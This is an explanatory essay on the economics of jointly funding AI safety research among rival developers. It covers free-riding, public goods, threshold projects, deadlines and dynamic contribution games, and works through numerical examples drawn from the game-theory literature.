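# Free-riding and deadline effects in jointly funded AI safety research

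## What is being funded, and the games used to study it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through accident or misuse. It includes tests of what a model can do, methods for reading its inner workings, and ways of training it to behave as its developer intends. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and some of this research would help all of them. Economists have long studied situations like this, in which several parties could each pay for something that all of them would use. The usual examples are fishing grounds, water supplies and national defence. The standard worry is free-riding, which means benefiting from research that others paid for while contributing little or nothing. When there is an end date (the last moment at which a firm can contribute, or at which a contribution can still be useful), what a firm should pay today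 depends on what it expects the others to pay before then.

AI developers run evaluations, which test a model's abilities and behaviour, before deciding whether to release it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both the companies and outside evaluators consider the science behind these tests far from sufficient. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Suppose there are four developers, and an outside team could build a method whose results carry over to real use. All four would adopt it, but each would prefer that the other three pay. Joint funds for such work already exist, including the AI Safety Fund of over $10 million that four developers and several philanthropists announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), and the Alignment Project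 led by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Which safety research is a public good

Economists call a good rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each combination. An oil reserve is both rivalrous and excludable (a private good), ocean fish are only rivalrous (a common good), a satellite network is only excludable (a club good), and a stable climate is neither (a public good). The inputs to safety research are private goods because chips, money and skilled researchers can only be in one place at a time, but the resulting knowledge is not a private good. A company can restrict a new technique for a while through intellectual property, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to influence practice across the field eventually,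 partly because open publication has been the norm there. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because ideas can be copied (*Position*, 2025).

Whether a result is a public good therefore depends a lot on what its owner does with it. When Google DeepMind openly released a large set of interpretability tools in December 2025, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as the largest such release so far, any rival could use them. A developer can also keep a result to itself, or developers can share results with each other without publishing them. A LessWrong post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests the industry's Frontier Model Forum could arrange such sharing. The shared results would then be a club good, which is easier to fund. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains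 that individual and group interests usually align well when a good is excludable but not used up, because the group can limit access to those who paid. However, developers outside the club go without the safety method.

Some safety work needs no joint fund because customers pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of hallucination, a model's habit of presenting invented claims as fact. A firm that solved it would win business in fields where errors are expensive, so competition pushes firms to spend on it. The same argument fails for rare catastrophes, where spending on prevention brings no dependable advantage over rivals. Even ordinary errors can leave a shortfall if the remedy is shared. In a model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a provider's safety training benefits every firm that builds on its AI model, while a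 downstream firm's own training benefits only that firm. The provider may underinvest, because the fees it collects do not fully compensate it for the value it creates. (Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.)

The publication record fits this picture reasonably well. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback in training, which also makes models more helpful to customers. Only 3 papers fell in the three areas with few or no papers where they expected company incentives to stay weak: deliberately built demonstrations of misbehaviour for study, risks from many AI systems interacting, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Published papers are an imperfect measure,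 since a company may withhold work on resisting attacks to avoid helping attackers, or any work that would improve a rival's products.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts papers across the whole field and finds that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. This rise coincided with the deployment of chat models, so more of the field's output probably now has some product value. The count does not show who funded the work.

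### What a firm counts as its gain

A firm's valuation is the monetary value of the completed research to that firm, before subtracting its own payment. It includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the harm also affects the firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that firms underinvest when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is. Ending free-riding would therefore fix only one of two shortfalls. Four developers who pooled their budgets perfectly would still fund less than the public would want, because their valuations leave out some of the harm to outsiders. Liability law could narrow this second gap by making developers pay for the harm. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that this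 also shrinks the coordination problem, since the developers would have to organise instead of the countless potential victims.

Shared risk raises the value of safety research to each developer. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe that starts at any one lab destroys what every lab hoped to gain. Each developer therefore benefits when a rival adopts a safety method, and has a selfish reason to want the method published.

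### The voluntary contribution mechanism

The simplest formal version of the problem is the voluntary contribution mechanism, the workhorse of laboratory research on cooperation. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2021), in *Reciprocity or community?*, describe its most common form. Each of n players starts with e units and decides how many, xᵢ, to put into a group account. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor g and divides it equally, whoever gave what. Player i ends with

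payoffᵢ = (e − xᵢ) + (g/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The ratio g/n is the marginal per capita return, which is what a contributor gets back from each unit it gives. In the example of the four developers, each has 10 units and g is 1.6, so the return is 0.4. The units a developer keeps represent whatever else it would do with the money, such as product work.

A unit given costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. It also returns 0.4 to each of the other three, so the group as a whole turns 1 unit into 1.6. If each firm gives all or nothing, the payoffs are:

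| Firms that give all 10 units | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | – |

Each firm does better when all four give (last row, 16 units) than when none do (first row, 10 units). Yet a firm that switches from keeping to giving ends up 6 units worse off, whatever the others do. If the other three give, for example, it goes from 22 to 16. Game theorists call giving nothing a dominant strategy, and if all four firms follow it, each ends up with 10 units.

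The conflict exists only while g lies between 1 and n. If g is below 1, the research is not worth funding, and if g is above n, each firm gets back more than it gives, so it contributes anyway. Real developers differ in size, so one of them might have a personal return above 1 while the rest do not. That developer would then pay alone and the others would free-ride. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for states, using Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", and the same reasoning applies to a very large developer.

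### Thresholds, refunds and money already spent

The voluntary contribution mechanism describes a continuous good, whose benefit rises with every unit contributed. Steady refinement of an existing training method is roughly this kind of good. A threshold project yields all or most of its benefit only when total contributions reach a set amount. Research with large upfront costs, which according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* includes exploratory safety research, is closer to a threshold project. Nobody knows in advance how much funding a scientific breakthrough will need, so the standard threshold model fits an engineering project with a cost estimate, such as a shared testing facility, better than it fits an open problem.

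This difference changes what a selfish firm should do. Suppose a project costs 24 units and is worth 10 to each of the four developers. If three of them have paid 6 each, the fourth gains by paying the last 6, so free-riding is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the other three pay nothing, the fourth would have to spend 24 to gain 10, so it is also stable for all four to pay nothing. Uneven splits can be stable too. If the firms pay 9, 9, 6 and 0, none of them gains by changing only its own payment. The four therefore have to agree on who pays what and trust that the total will be reached.

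How much a firm risks by going first depends on the refund rule. In a contribution game, the project spends each payment as it arrives and refunds nothing if it fails. In a subscription game, firms make pledges, and an organiser collects them only if the total covers the cost. If three firms offer 6 units each, the fourth offers nothing, and the project fails, the three lose 18 units in total in a contribution game and nothing in a subscription game. This is one reason theorists expect more worthwhile projects to be completed in subscription games. A research grant usually resembles a contribution game, because money spent on salaries and computing time can't be recovered.

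Money of that kind is a sunk contribution. The firm cannot recover it, so it should affect a rational firm's later choices only by reducing what remains to pay. Suppose a developer has already put 6 units into the project, 9 units are still missing, and the other three developers have stopped contributing. It should pay the 9, because finishing leaves it 5 down (a total outlay of 15 against a valuation of 10), while stopping leaves it 6 down. If 12 units were missing, it should stop.

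### Working back from the last move

When firms pay in sequence, theorists solve the game by backward induction. They start from the final move and work back to the first, assuming that each player will choose what is best for it at every later move. For example, suppose a project costs 12, and developers A and B each value it at 10. A pays first, B pays second, and then the opportunity closes.

At the final move, B will cover the remaining cost if it is no more than 10. A can foresee this, so it pays 2 and leaves 10 for B. B is then indifferent between paying and not paying, and is assumed to pay, as is conventional. If A paid slightly more, B would strictly prefer to pay. A gains 8 and B gains nothing, although the firms differ only in the order of their turns. B is the last contributor in both senses, since it has the final turn and its payment completes the project.

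B might try to do better by announcing beforehand that it will never pay more than 6. If A believed this, A would pay 6 and each would gain 4. Neither firm could then do better by changing only its own plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But the announcement is not credible. If A paid only 3, B would still spend 9 on something worth 10 rather than get nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so it excludes empty threats like this one. Tsoy applies the same reasoning to the AI supply chain, starting from the downstream firms' production decisions and working back to the provider's first investment in safety.

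Delay changes these amounts. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received one period later, and is close to 1 for a patient firm. Suppose δ is 0.9, B pays one period after A, and the research is finished one period after that. At its turn, B values the result at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and will pay at most 9, so A has to put in 3. A is two periods away from the benefit, so it values the result at 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and gains 5.1 instead of 8.

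All of this assumes that both firms know the cost, each other's valuations and which move is the last. Developers deciding whether to fund alignment research are unlikely to know the cost or either valuation precisely, and which move is the last depends on what sort of end date they face.

### Three kinds of end date

A fund's closing date is the deadline that best matches the theory, because an organiser sets it, every firm knows it, and late payments do not count. But organisers can extend it, and a firm that expects an extension has little reason to treat the announced date as final. The research can also still go ahead after a missed closing date, since the team may find money elsewhere.

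A policy or release date works differently, because it limits when the result is useful. An evaluation method meant to inform a model's release has to be ready before the release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A method that is not ready when such a body writes its first standards may have to wait for a revision. If the work takes six months, the money has to arrive at least six months before the decision. Developers control some of these dates and can postpone a release if the tests are late.

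The third kind of deadline is the date after which the research comes too late to prevent the harm, and nobody knows when that is. Gan illustrates it with a model of AI development, from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage, but the model counts danger only up to the end of this period, so knowledge gained afterwards has no value in it. If three labs race, the period lasts 18 months, with three quarters of the danger in the last 3. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, it would last 69 months. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show that this deadline depends partly on how fast developers move, which a fixed closing date does not capture.

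If the deadline is uncertain and has no known latest date, firms cannot reason backwards from a final move. Theorists then often treat the risk as extra impatience. If the research has a chance p of becoming useless before the next period, a firm with discount factor δ discounts the next period's payoffs by δ(1 − p) instead. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk give 0.81.

### What each kind of evidence can show

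Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions and which assumption produces a result, as the order of moves did for A and B, but not whether companies reason this way. Experiments test whether people do, by changing one rule and holding the others fixed. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson report that players of the voluntary contribution mechanism typically give about half their endowment in the first round, where theory predicts they will give nothing, and less as the rounds go on. But the players are anonymous, so they don't face the reputational and legal pressures that a company does, and most have been students at Western universities. Contribution levels vary a good deal between cultures, so it is uncertain how people in general would behave, let alone a corporate board.

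Fundraising drives and research consortia involve real money and deadlines, but organisers seldom choose deadlines at random, so a drive with a tight deadline may differ from one without in other ways that affect giving. Charity donors also do not compete with one another for customers, as AI developers do. Reports on joint AI safety funds do cover AI developers, but only a few such funds exist. These reports can refute the claim that rival developers never pay for shared research, but they cannot show what the same developers would have paid under another deadline or refund rule.

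## Theory: contributing in rounds before a fixed end date

Suppose the four developers pay into a joint fund every quarter, and the fund closes after a fixed number of quarters. The extra rounds might discourage free-riding, since the other firms could respond to a firm that gives nothing in one quarter by giving nothing in the next. Whether they do depends mostly on how the benefit of the research grows with the money.

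### Why giving unravels for a continuous good

Suppose the voluntary contribution mechanism runs for twelve quarters, with each of the four developers again receiving 10 units a quarter and each unit given returning 0.4 to every developer. In the twelfth quarter there are no later contributions to influence, so the developers face the single-round game, in which each does best by keeping its 10 units. They all know this in the eleventh quarter. Giving then cannot earn a reward in the twelfth, and withholding cannot bring a punishment, because everyone will give nothing in the twelfth regardless. So each developer keeps its units in the eleventh quarter too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Each developer ends with 120 units, when full giving by all four would have left it with 192.

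*Super-Nash Performance* (2019) notes that in this game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player contributes nothing in every round. A higher marginal per capita return does not change this as long as it stays below 1.

The argument works only if everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose instead that the fund closes after each quarter with probability p. A firm that keeps its units while the others give theirs gets 22 that quarter instead of 16. If the others then never give again, it gets 10 instead of 16 in every later quarter. It gains 6 once and loses 6 per quarter afterwards, so full giving is stable when δ(1 − p) is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, this holds even if the risk of closure is as high as 44% a quarter. Kamada and Kandori (2019), in *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, make a similar point with two samurai who guard a village against bandits.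 The bandits will attack only once, on an unknown night, so each samurai has a reason to keep showing up at the gate as long as the other does.

The prediction of exactly zero also depends on the constant return. If the first units of research are worth more to a firm than they cost, the firm will pay for some research even in the last round. In *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, Ferrari, Riedel and Steg (2018) study contributors who divide their wealth between private consumption and a public good over a fixed period. Contributors cannot take contributions back, and they gain less from each further unit of the good. In the symmetric case, total spending on the good is positive but lower than a planner who cared about everyone would choose. Each contributor takes the others' payment plans as given, so nobody reacts to a missed payment.

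*Essays in Revision Games* (Kamada, 2012) lists several ways theorists have found to avoid unravelling. Cooperation can survive if players have limited rationality, care about their reputation or each other, or are uncertain about when the deadline falls. It can also survive if the final round has more than one equilibrium. Players can then plan to finish on the good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated so far and on the bad one otherwise, which gives them a reason to cooperate early. A threshold project can provide this kind of final round.

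### A jump in benefit at completion

Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, analyse a project that several parties fund over a number of rounds. In each round, every firm can contribute any amount, and all of them pay simultaneously. Between rounds they see only the total, not who gave what. If X is the total so far and X* is the cost of the whole project, each firm's benefit is

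λX while X is below X*, and V once X reaches X*

Here λ is what one unit of contributions is worth to each firm while the project is incomplete. It is less than 1, so no firm would pay for partial results just for its own benefit. V is what the finished project is worth to each firm. The interesting case is when V is larger than λX*, so that the benefit jumps at completion. A shared testing facility might fit this case, since a half-built one yields some usable test procedures but most of the value comes when it can run complete evaluations.

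Now consider the last round, and suppose an amount c is missing. A firm that pays all of c ends the round with V − c. If it pays nothing, the total stays at X* − c and the firm gets λ(X* − c). Paying is at least as good when V − c ≥ λ(X* − c), which rearranges to

c ≤ c* = (V − λX*)/(1 − λ)

The critical contribution c* is the most that one firm will pay to complete the project in a single round. When several firms split the missing amount, the same limit applies to each firm's share, because each firm compares its share with what it would get if the project fell short by that amount. If there is no jump, V equals λX*, so c* is zero and the unravelling argument applies as before.

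With X* = 100, V = 40 and λ = 0.3, the finished project is worth 160 to the four developers together and costs 100, so they would benefit from completing it. If they split the cost equally, each pays 25 and gains 15. But c* is (40 − 30)/0.7, or about 14.3, so four contributions of that size total only about 57. In a single round, no developer can rely on the others to pay 25, because one that withheld its share would leave the total at 75 and collect 0.3 × 75 = 22.5, which is more than 15. The project therefore cannot be completed, and because each unit given towards an incomplete project costs the giver 1 and returns 0.3, all four give nothing.

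With two rounds, there is an equilibrium in which each firm pays 11 in the first and 14 in the second. The first round raises 44, which leaves 56 to raise in the second, just under the maximum of 57 that four firms will pay in a last round. The table compares following this plan with paying nothing in a given round.

| Round | Gain from following the plan | Gain from paying nothing in this round |
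| --- | --- | --- |
| First (11 each) | 40 − 25 = 15 | 0.3 × 33 = 9.9 |
| Second (14 each) | 40 − 25 = 15 | 0.3 × 86 − 11 = 14.8 |

A firm that withholds its 14 in the second round leaves the total at 86, and it has already spent 11. A firm that withholds its 11 in the first round leaves the total at 33 and ends with 9.9, because funding then stops. It stops because 67 units are still missing and the firms will pay at most 57 between them in the one remaining round. The low total makes giving nothing each firm's best choice, even if no firm wants to punish the defaulter or knows who it was.

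If the shortfall is small, such as one firm paying 10 instead of 11, the others could still finish the project by paying slightly more than 14 each. Stopping and covering the gap are then both equilibria, the first because no firm will pay for the rest alone. The plan therefore deters small cuts only if each firm expects the others to stop unless the full 44 has been paid.

### Many rounds, patience and similar valuations

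Marx and Matthews show that players can essentially complete the project in equilibrium if the horizon is long, their preferences are similar, and either they are patient or the rounds follow each other quickly. These equilibria are perfect Bayesian, a concept that extends subgame perfection to games where players do not see all of each other's moves.

Additional rounds help because they divide the cost into payments small enough for a firm to risk. In the two-round plan, the margin in the second round is only 0.2, so a firm whose true valuation was 39 would default. With three rounds, the firms could pay 10, then 8, then 7. A firm would again gain 15 by following the plan, but at most 9.9 by stopping in any round. Each valuation could then fall almost to 35 before anyone defaulted.

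If the jump is small, the firms need a long horizon. Suppose each firm values the finished project at 33 instead of 40. The group still gains 32 from completing it, but c* falls to 4.3 and the last round can raise only 17. No three-round plan reaches 100, but a four-round plan just does, with each firm paying about 8.1, 7.1, 5.5 and then 4.3. The payments have to shrink because, as the total approaches 100, a firm already has most of the benefit without paying more.

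Patience matters because a firm pays early for a benefit that comes mostly later. The calculation here assumes that benefits flow from the first round on, and that 0.3X and 40 are the values of streams that continue indefinitely. In the two-round plan, a firm pays 11 now and receives one round's worth of benefits from the first 44 units, which is (1 − δ) × 13.2. In the next round it pays 14 and begins to receive a stream worth 40, for a net value today of 26δ. The plan is therefore worth 2.2 + 12.8δ to the firm. Defaulting at once gives 9.9, so firms will keep to the plan only if δ is at least 0.6. Companies are not that impatient from one quarter to the next, but a large risk that the research comes too late would have the same effect as impatience.

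The last round shows why the firms need similar preferences. A firm that valued the finished project at 30 would get almost 30 from a project that was almost complete, so completion would bring no jump in its benefit. It would pay nothing in the last round, and the other three would pay at most 43. The first round would have to raise 57 instead of 43.

Funding in rounds does not have to be slow. According to Marx and Matthews, the completion time in some of the equilibria shrinks to zero as the rounds get shorter. The firms need a chance to see one set of payments before they make the next, and weekly instalments would give them that just as well as quarterly ones.

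It is much less certain how the firms will split the cost. Matthews (2013), in *Achievable outcomes of dynamic contribution games*, considers a wider class of games, in which players raise their contributions step by step. He finds that any efficient outcome they can come close to must lie in the core, which means that no group of players could do better by breaking away and funding the work among themselves. In some of these games, when rounds are very short, players can come close to any outcome in the core. For the four developers, the core requirement is weak. It rules out a split in which some firm pays more than 40 but allows payments of 40, 40, 20 and 0, so a project can be completed efficiently while one firm free-rides.

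### The equilibrium in which nobody pays

The main limitation of these results is that contributing nothing remains an equilibrium. However many rounds there are, no developer will pay the whole 100 alone for something worth 40 to it. Rounds therefore make full funding possible, but firms may not reach it. An organiser who publishes a schedule of instalments may help by giving the firms a common expectation, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will believe the schedule.

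The threat to stop also faces what economists call the problem of renegotiation. In the three-round plan, suppose one firm skips its first payment of 10. The four firms could still raise the missing 70 units in the remaining two rounds by paying 17.5 each. The three that had already paid would then gain 12.5 each overall, whereas stopping would leave each of them 1 unit down, so they have good reason to forgive the default. But a firm that expects forgiveness will default, since it would gain 22.5 this way and only 15 by following the plan. Marx and Matthews do not require their equilibria to withstand renegotiation, because their players cannot agree on a new plan halfway through.

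The two-round plan is better protected, since after a full default the money cannot be raised in time. Adding rounds therefore makes honest payment more attractive while making the threat to stop less believable. For AI developers, whose staff can talk to each other at any time, the second effect could be serious. (Competition law may limit what they discuss, but it is unlikely to stop them from discussing a research budget.)

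An outside donor, such as the philanthropists in the AI Safety Fund, can also weaken the threat. If the firms expected a donor to cover any missing instalment in the two-round plan, a firm could skip its first instalment of 11, pay 14 in the second round and gain 26. A donor who wants the firms to pay would do better to commit a fixed sum at the start, which lowers the amount they have to raise without rewarding a firm that skips a payment.

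### When early giving lowers later giving

In the four-firm example, early giving leads to more giving later. A first-round total of 44 is followed by another 56, while a total of 33 is followed by nothing. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, find the opposite for a good that builds up continuously and yields a flow of benefits, with no threshold or end date. In their model, free-riding gets worse when contributors can observe the accumulated total and adjust to it, because they can then free-ride on future contributions as well as current ones.

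A small example with two rounds shows how this happens. Two firms each get a benefit of 10X − X²/2 from a final total of X, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Giving x units in a round costs a firm x²/2, so splitting a payment across rounds costs less than making it all at once. (*Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (Kwon, 2019) notes that costs also grow quadratically in Fershtman and Nitzan's model.) If both firms could commit at the start to their payments in both rounds, each would give 2 units per round, for a total of 8. If they cannot, each firm realises that an extra unit in the first round will lead both of them to give a third of a unit less in the second, so the final total will rise by only a third of a unit. Each therefore gives about 1.5 units in the first round and 2.3 in the second, for a total of 7.7. The total that would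 maximise the firms' combined benefit net of costs is 8.9.

Letting contributors see the total causes only a modest loss in this example, and contributions stay far above zero. Still, where contributions pay for steady refinement of a training method, a published running total gives each developer a reason to hold back and let the others continue, so multi-year commitments made at the outset should raise more. The opposite advice applies to a facility with a fixed cost, where the firms need to see the running total because it gives each of them a reason not to default.

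Another difference between the two results is that Fershtman and Nitzan's contributors respond only to how much has accumulated, while Marx and Matthews' can also respond to whether the total is on schedule. In a game without an end date, firms could sustain more giving, even for a continuous good, by threatening to stop if the total falls behind schedule, as they did with the fund that might close after any quarter.

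Kwon assumes instead that each unit costs the same however many a firm gives at once. Two firms maintain a shared stock that shrinks over time, as the goodwill from advertising does. Either firm could restore the stock immediately with one large payment, but in one equilibrium both contribute gradually and the stock stays too low. When the firms differ, this equilibrium breaks down, and at least one firm makes lump-sum payments instead, with a less wasteful outcome. Differences between firms can therefore help with a good that needs constant upkeep, even though similarity helps with the one-off threshold project.

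### Revising pledges until the deadline

Instalments are irreversible, but a fund may also collect pledges that firms can change until it closes. Kamada and Kandori (2020) study this kind of situation in *Revision Games*. Players announce an action at the start, get chances to revise it at random moments, and see each other's revisions. Only the actions in place at the deadline take effect. Players can sometimes cooperate even though they carry out an action only once.

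The firms follow a plan that sets the pledge each should hold when a chance to revise comes with time t remaining. If either firm deviates, both pledge nothing from the next revision on. Suppose chances to revise arrive at an average rate of r per month. A firm that cuts its pledge with t months left avoids punishment only if no further chance comes, which has probability e^(−rt). With a long time left, avoiding punishment is unlikely and the full pledge is safe. As the deadline approaches, it becomes almost certain, so the temptation to cut must shrink towards zero. Kamada explains that the temptation must also shrink fast enough, because the benefit from the other firm's future cooperation shrinks at the same time.

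For an ordinary linear public good, random revision times do not by themselves prevent unravelling. Suppose two firms each receive 0.6 from every unit either one contributes. If both pledge x, each gains 0.2x, but a firm that cuts its pledge to zero gains a further 0.4x. The gain from cutting is therefore twice the benefit of mutual pledges, however small x is. No positive pledge is stable near the deadline, so there is no later cooperation to support earlier pledges. Kamada and Kandori show that pledging nothing throughout is then the only equilibrium of this type.

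The result changes when the first units cost almost nothing to give. In Kamada and Kandori's example, each player produces something that benefits the other, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Suppose a pledge of x is worth x to the other firm and costs the giver x²/2, so that the best mutual pledge is 1. Halving the pledge then divides the temptation to withdraw it by four but the benefit only by about two. If one chance to revise comes per month on average, the best plan is to hold the full pledge until a month before the deadline and then, at any revision, lower it to the number of months left. A firm that can revise a week before the end pledges about a quarter of the full amount. With 37% probability, no chance comes in the last month and the full pledges stand. On average, each firm gets 74% of what full cooperation would have given it.

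More frequent revisions would not change this figure, because Kamada proves that the distribution of final actions does not depend on how often chances to revise arrive, provided the game starts early enough. If chances came once a week, the firms would start lowering their pledges a week before the deadline instead of a month, and their final pledges would be the same on average.

Whether developers could cooperate in this way depends on what they pledge. Staff time might have the right cost structure, since a company can easily lend its least busy researchers for a few days but would find each further month harder to spare. Cash is closer to the linear case, because a large company can spare the last unit pledged about as easily as the first. If a cash fund for a continuous good let firms lower their pledges until the closing date, theory would predict that the pledges end at zero. For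 a threshold project, the organiser could let firms raise their pledges but never lower them, which would make each pledge as irreversible as the instalments in the four-firm example.

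## Theory: taking turns, sunk payments and who pays last

In the models of the previous section, all the firms could pay in every round, but companies often take turns. One announces a grant, the others look at how much is still missing, and one of them responds. In theory, there is then usually only one equilibrium outcome, which specifies how much each firm pays, whereas full funding and no funding could both be equilibria with simultaneous rounds.

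### Equal partners and small steps

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, study two partners who take turns paying for a project until it is finished. The partners cannot sign a contract and face no deadline, each payment is sunk, and an unfinished project is worth nothing. The cost of paying is strictly convex, so doubling a payment more than doubles its cost to the payer, as when a company lends out its least busy researchers first. Admati and Perry show that this game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium path. The partners approach completion in small steps, and they fail to complete some projects worth more to them than they cost.

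The small steps arise because each firm wants to leave the last payment to the other. Suppose two firms each value the finished research at 70, δ is 0.9 per turn, and the cost of paying is only slightly convex, so a payment of 10 costs almost exactly 10. If x units are missing, the firm whose turn it is can finish the project and gain 70 − x. If it waits, the best possible outcome is that the other firm finishes one turn later, which is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. So it finishes at once if no more than 7 units are missing.

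If slightly more than 7 units are missing, the firm pays only the excess and leaves the last 7 to the other firm. It then gets 63 minus its payment. If it waited, the other firm would pay the excess, and the first firm would have to pay the last 7 itself two turns from now. Waiting is therefore worth 0.81 × 63, or about 51, so the firm will pay up to 12 now rather than wait. Working backwards, the same reasoning gives limits of 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 for the three steps before this one, each 19% smaller than the step after it. These steps never add up to more than 70, however many turns the firms take.

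A project that costs 100 therefore gets no money, although it is worth 140 to the two firms together. A project that costs 60 gets finished, but takes ten turns. The first firm could pay the whole 60 immediately and gain 10, but it prefers to pay in small steps because they bring it very slightly more than 10, even after the delay. The other firm gains about 10.5 instead of the 70 it would have gained from immediate completion. The delay destroys roughly three quarters of what the two could have gained together.

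The slight convexity matters because, with exactly linear costs, the first firm would be indifferent between paying in small steps and paying everything at once. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2026) point out in *Collaboration between and within groups* that identical partners with linear costs have a second equilibrium in which they complete the project in one step.

Admati and Perry also analyse the project as a subscription game and find that the outcome is efficient. A firm that has pledged 40 towards something it values at 70 has 30 left to gain, so it will add at most 30. In a contribution game, a firm's earlier payment of 40 is sunk, so a rational firm will add up to another 70, although people in experiments do not always reason like this. Each firm is cautious about paying because it knows that a payment will not protect it from having to pay again.

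These results assume that the firms know each other's valuations. Malueg (2009) describes the subscription game as well understood under full information but harder to analyse when valuations are private, especially if nobody can set the rules and commit to them. AI developers are closer to the private case, since none publishes what a safety result would be worth to it. An organiser who collects pledges before research starts should still reduce the firms' fear of paying twice, but can no longer guarantee an efficient outcome.

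### Unequal valuations

The small steps depend on the partners being alike. *Voluntary contributions to a joint project with asymmetric agents* (Compte and Jehiel, 2003) keeps the alternating turns and sunk payments but assumes linear costs and two firms that value the project differently. In equilibrium, the firms make at most two payments, both large. *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) restates this equilibrium in formulas that make it easy to work through an example.

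Suppose firm 1 values the research at 60 and firm 2 values it at 80. The project costs 100, δ is 0.9, and firm 1 moves first. Neither firm would pay for the project alone, but together they stand to gain 40. In equilibrium firm 1 pays 20, and on the next turn firm 2 pays the remaining 80. Firm 1 receives its benefit one turn after it pays, so it gains 0.9 × 60 − 20 = 34. Firm 2 pays its whole valuation and gains nothing.

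In general, if V₁ is smaller than V₂ and the cost K lies between V₂ and δV₁ + V₂, then

firm 1 pays K − V₂ and gains δV₁ + V₂ − K, while firm 2 pays V₂ and gains 0

Firm 2 ends up in this position because it loses a tenth of 80, or 8 units, with each turn of delay, while firm 1 loses only a tenth of 60, or 6 units. Suppose 7 units are missing. If it is firm 2's turn, it finishes at once, because 80 − 7 = 73 is more than the 72 it would get if firm 1 finished a turn later. Firm 1 would rather wait, because 60 − 7 = 53 is less than the 54 it gets if firm 2 finishes a turn later. Firm 1 can therefore count on firm 2 to pay the last 8 units.

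This small advantage grows as we reason backwards. If slightly more than 8 units are missing and firm 2 waits, firm 1 will pay only the excess over 8, and firm 2 will pay the 8 two turns from now. Waiting is therefore worth 0.81 × 72, or about 58, to firm 2, so it does better to finish immediately whenever 22 or fewer units are missing. Firm 1 can then count on firm 2 for the last 22. Repeating the argument raises the figure to 33, then to 42, and eventually to almost 80. Firm 2 would like to announce that it will pay no more than 50, but firm 1 has no reason to believe it, since firm 2 would still rather finish than wait.

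The size of the difference in valuations hardly matters. With valuations of 69 and 71, the first firm would pay 29 and gain about 33, and the second would pay 71 and gain nothing. If the valuations are equal, either firm can take either role in equilibrium. So if two developers value a safety method almost equally, each would want to appear to value it slightly less than the other does. This would be hard for a developer that has told the public how much it cares about safety.

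The order of turns matters much less. If firm 2 goes first, it pays nothing on that turn, and the same two payments follow one turn later. Firm 1's gain falls from 34 to 30.6, and firm 2 still gains nothing. The result changes if the project is cheap enough for firm 2 to fund alone. At a cost of 75, firm 2 pays for the whole project and keeps a small gain.

Some worthwhile projects still fail. Suppose the cost rises to 137, which is less than the 140 the research is worth to the two firms. Firm 2 will pay at most 80, so firm 1 would have to pay 57. But firm 1 has to pay one turn before it benefits, when the finished research is worth only 54 to it, so neither firm pays anything. Projects fail in this way only if they cost more than 134 (δV₁ + V₂), and the gap between 134 and 140 closes as the firms become more patient. Two firms that each valued the research at 70 and were stuck in the small-step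 equilibrium could not fund even a project costing 71.

### Adding an end date

Neither Admati and Perry nor Compte and Jehiel give their games a last turn. The following derivation is not from either paper. It adds a last turn to the two-firm example and drops discounting, so the firms care how much they pay but not when. As before, an indifferent firm is assumed to complete the project.

Suppose firm 2 has the final turn. As in the earlier example of developers A and B, firm 1 pays 20 on the turn before, just enough to leave firm 2 a bill of 80, equal to its valuation. Firm 2 would gain nothing by paying on the turn before that, so it waits. If it paid 10, firm 1 would pay 10 instead of 20, and firm 2 would still face a bill of 80 at the end. If it paid 30, firm 1 would pay nothing and firm 2 would bear the whole cost. Adding earlier turns only lets firm 1 choose on which of its turns to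 pay its 20. Firm 1 gains 40 and firm 2 gains nothing, as in the endless game.

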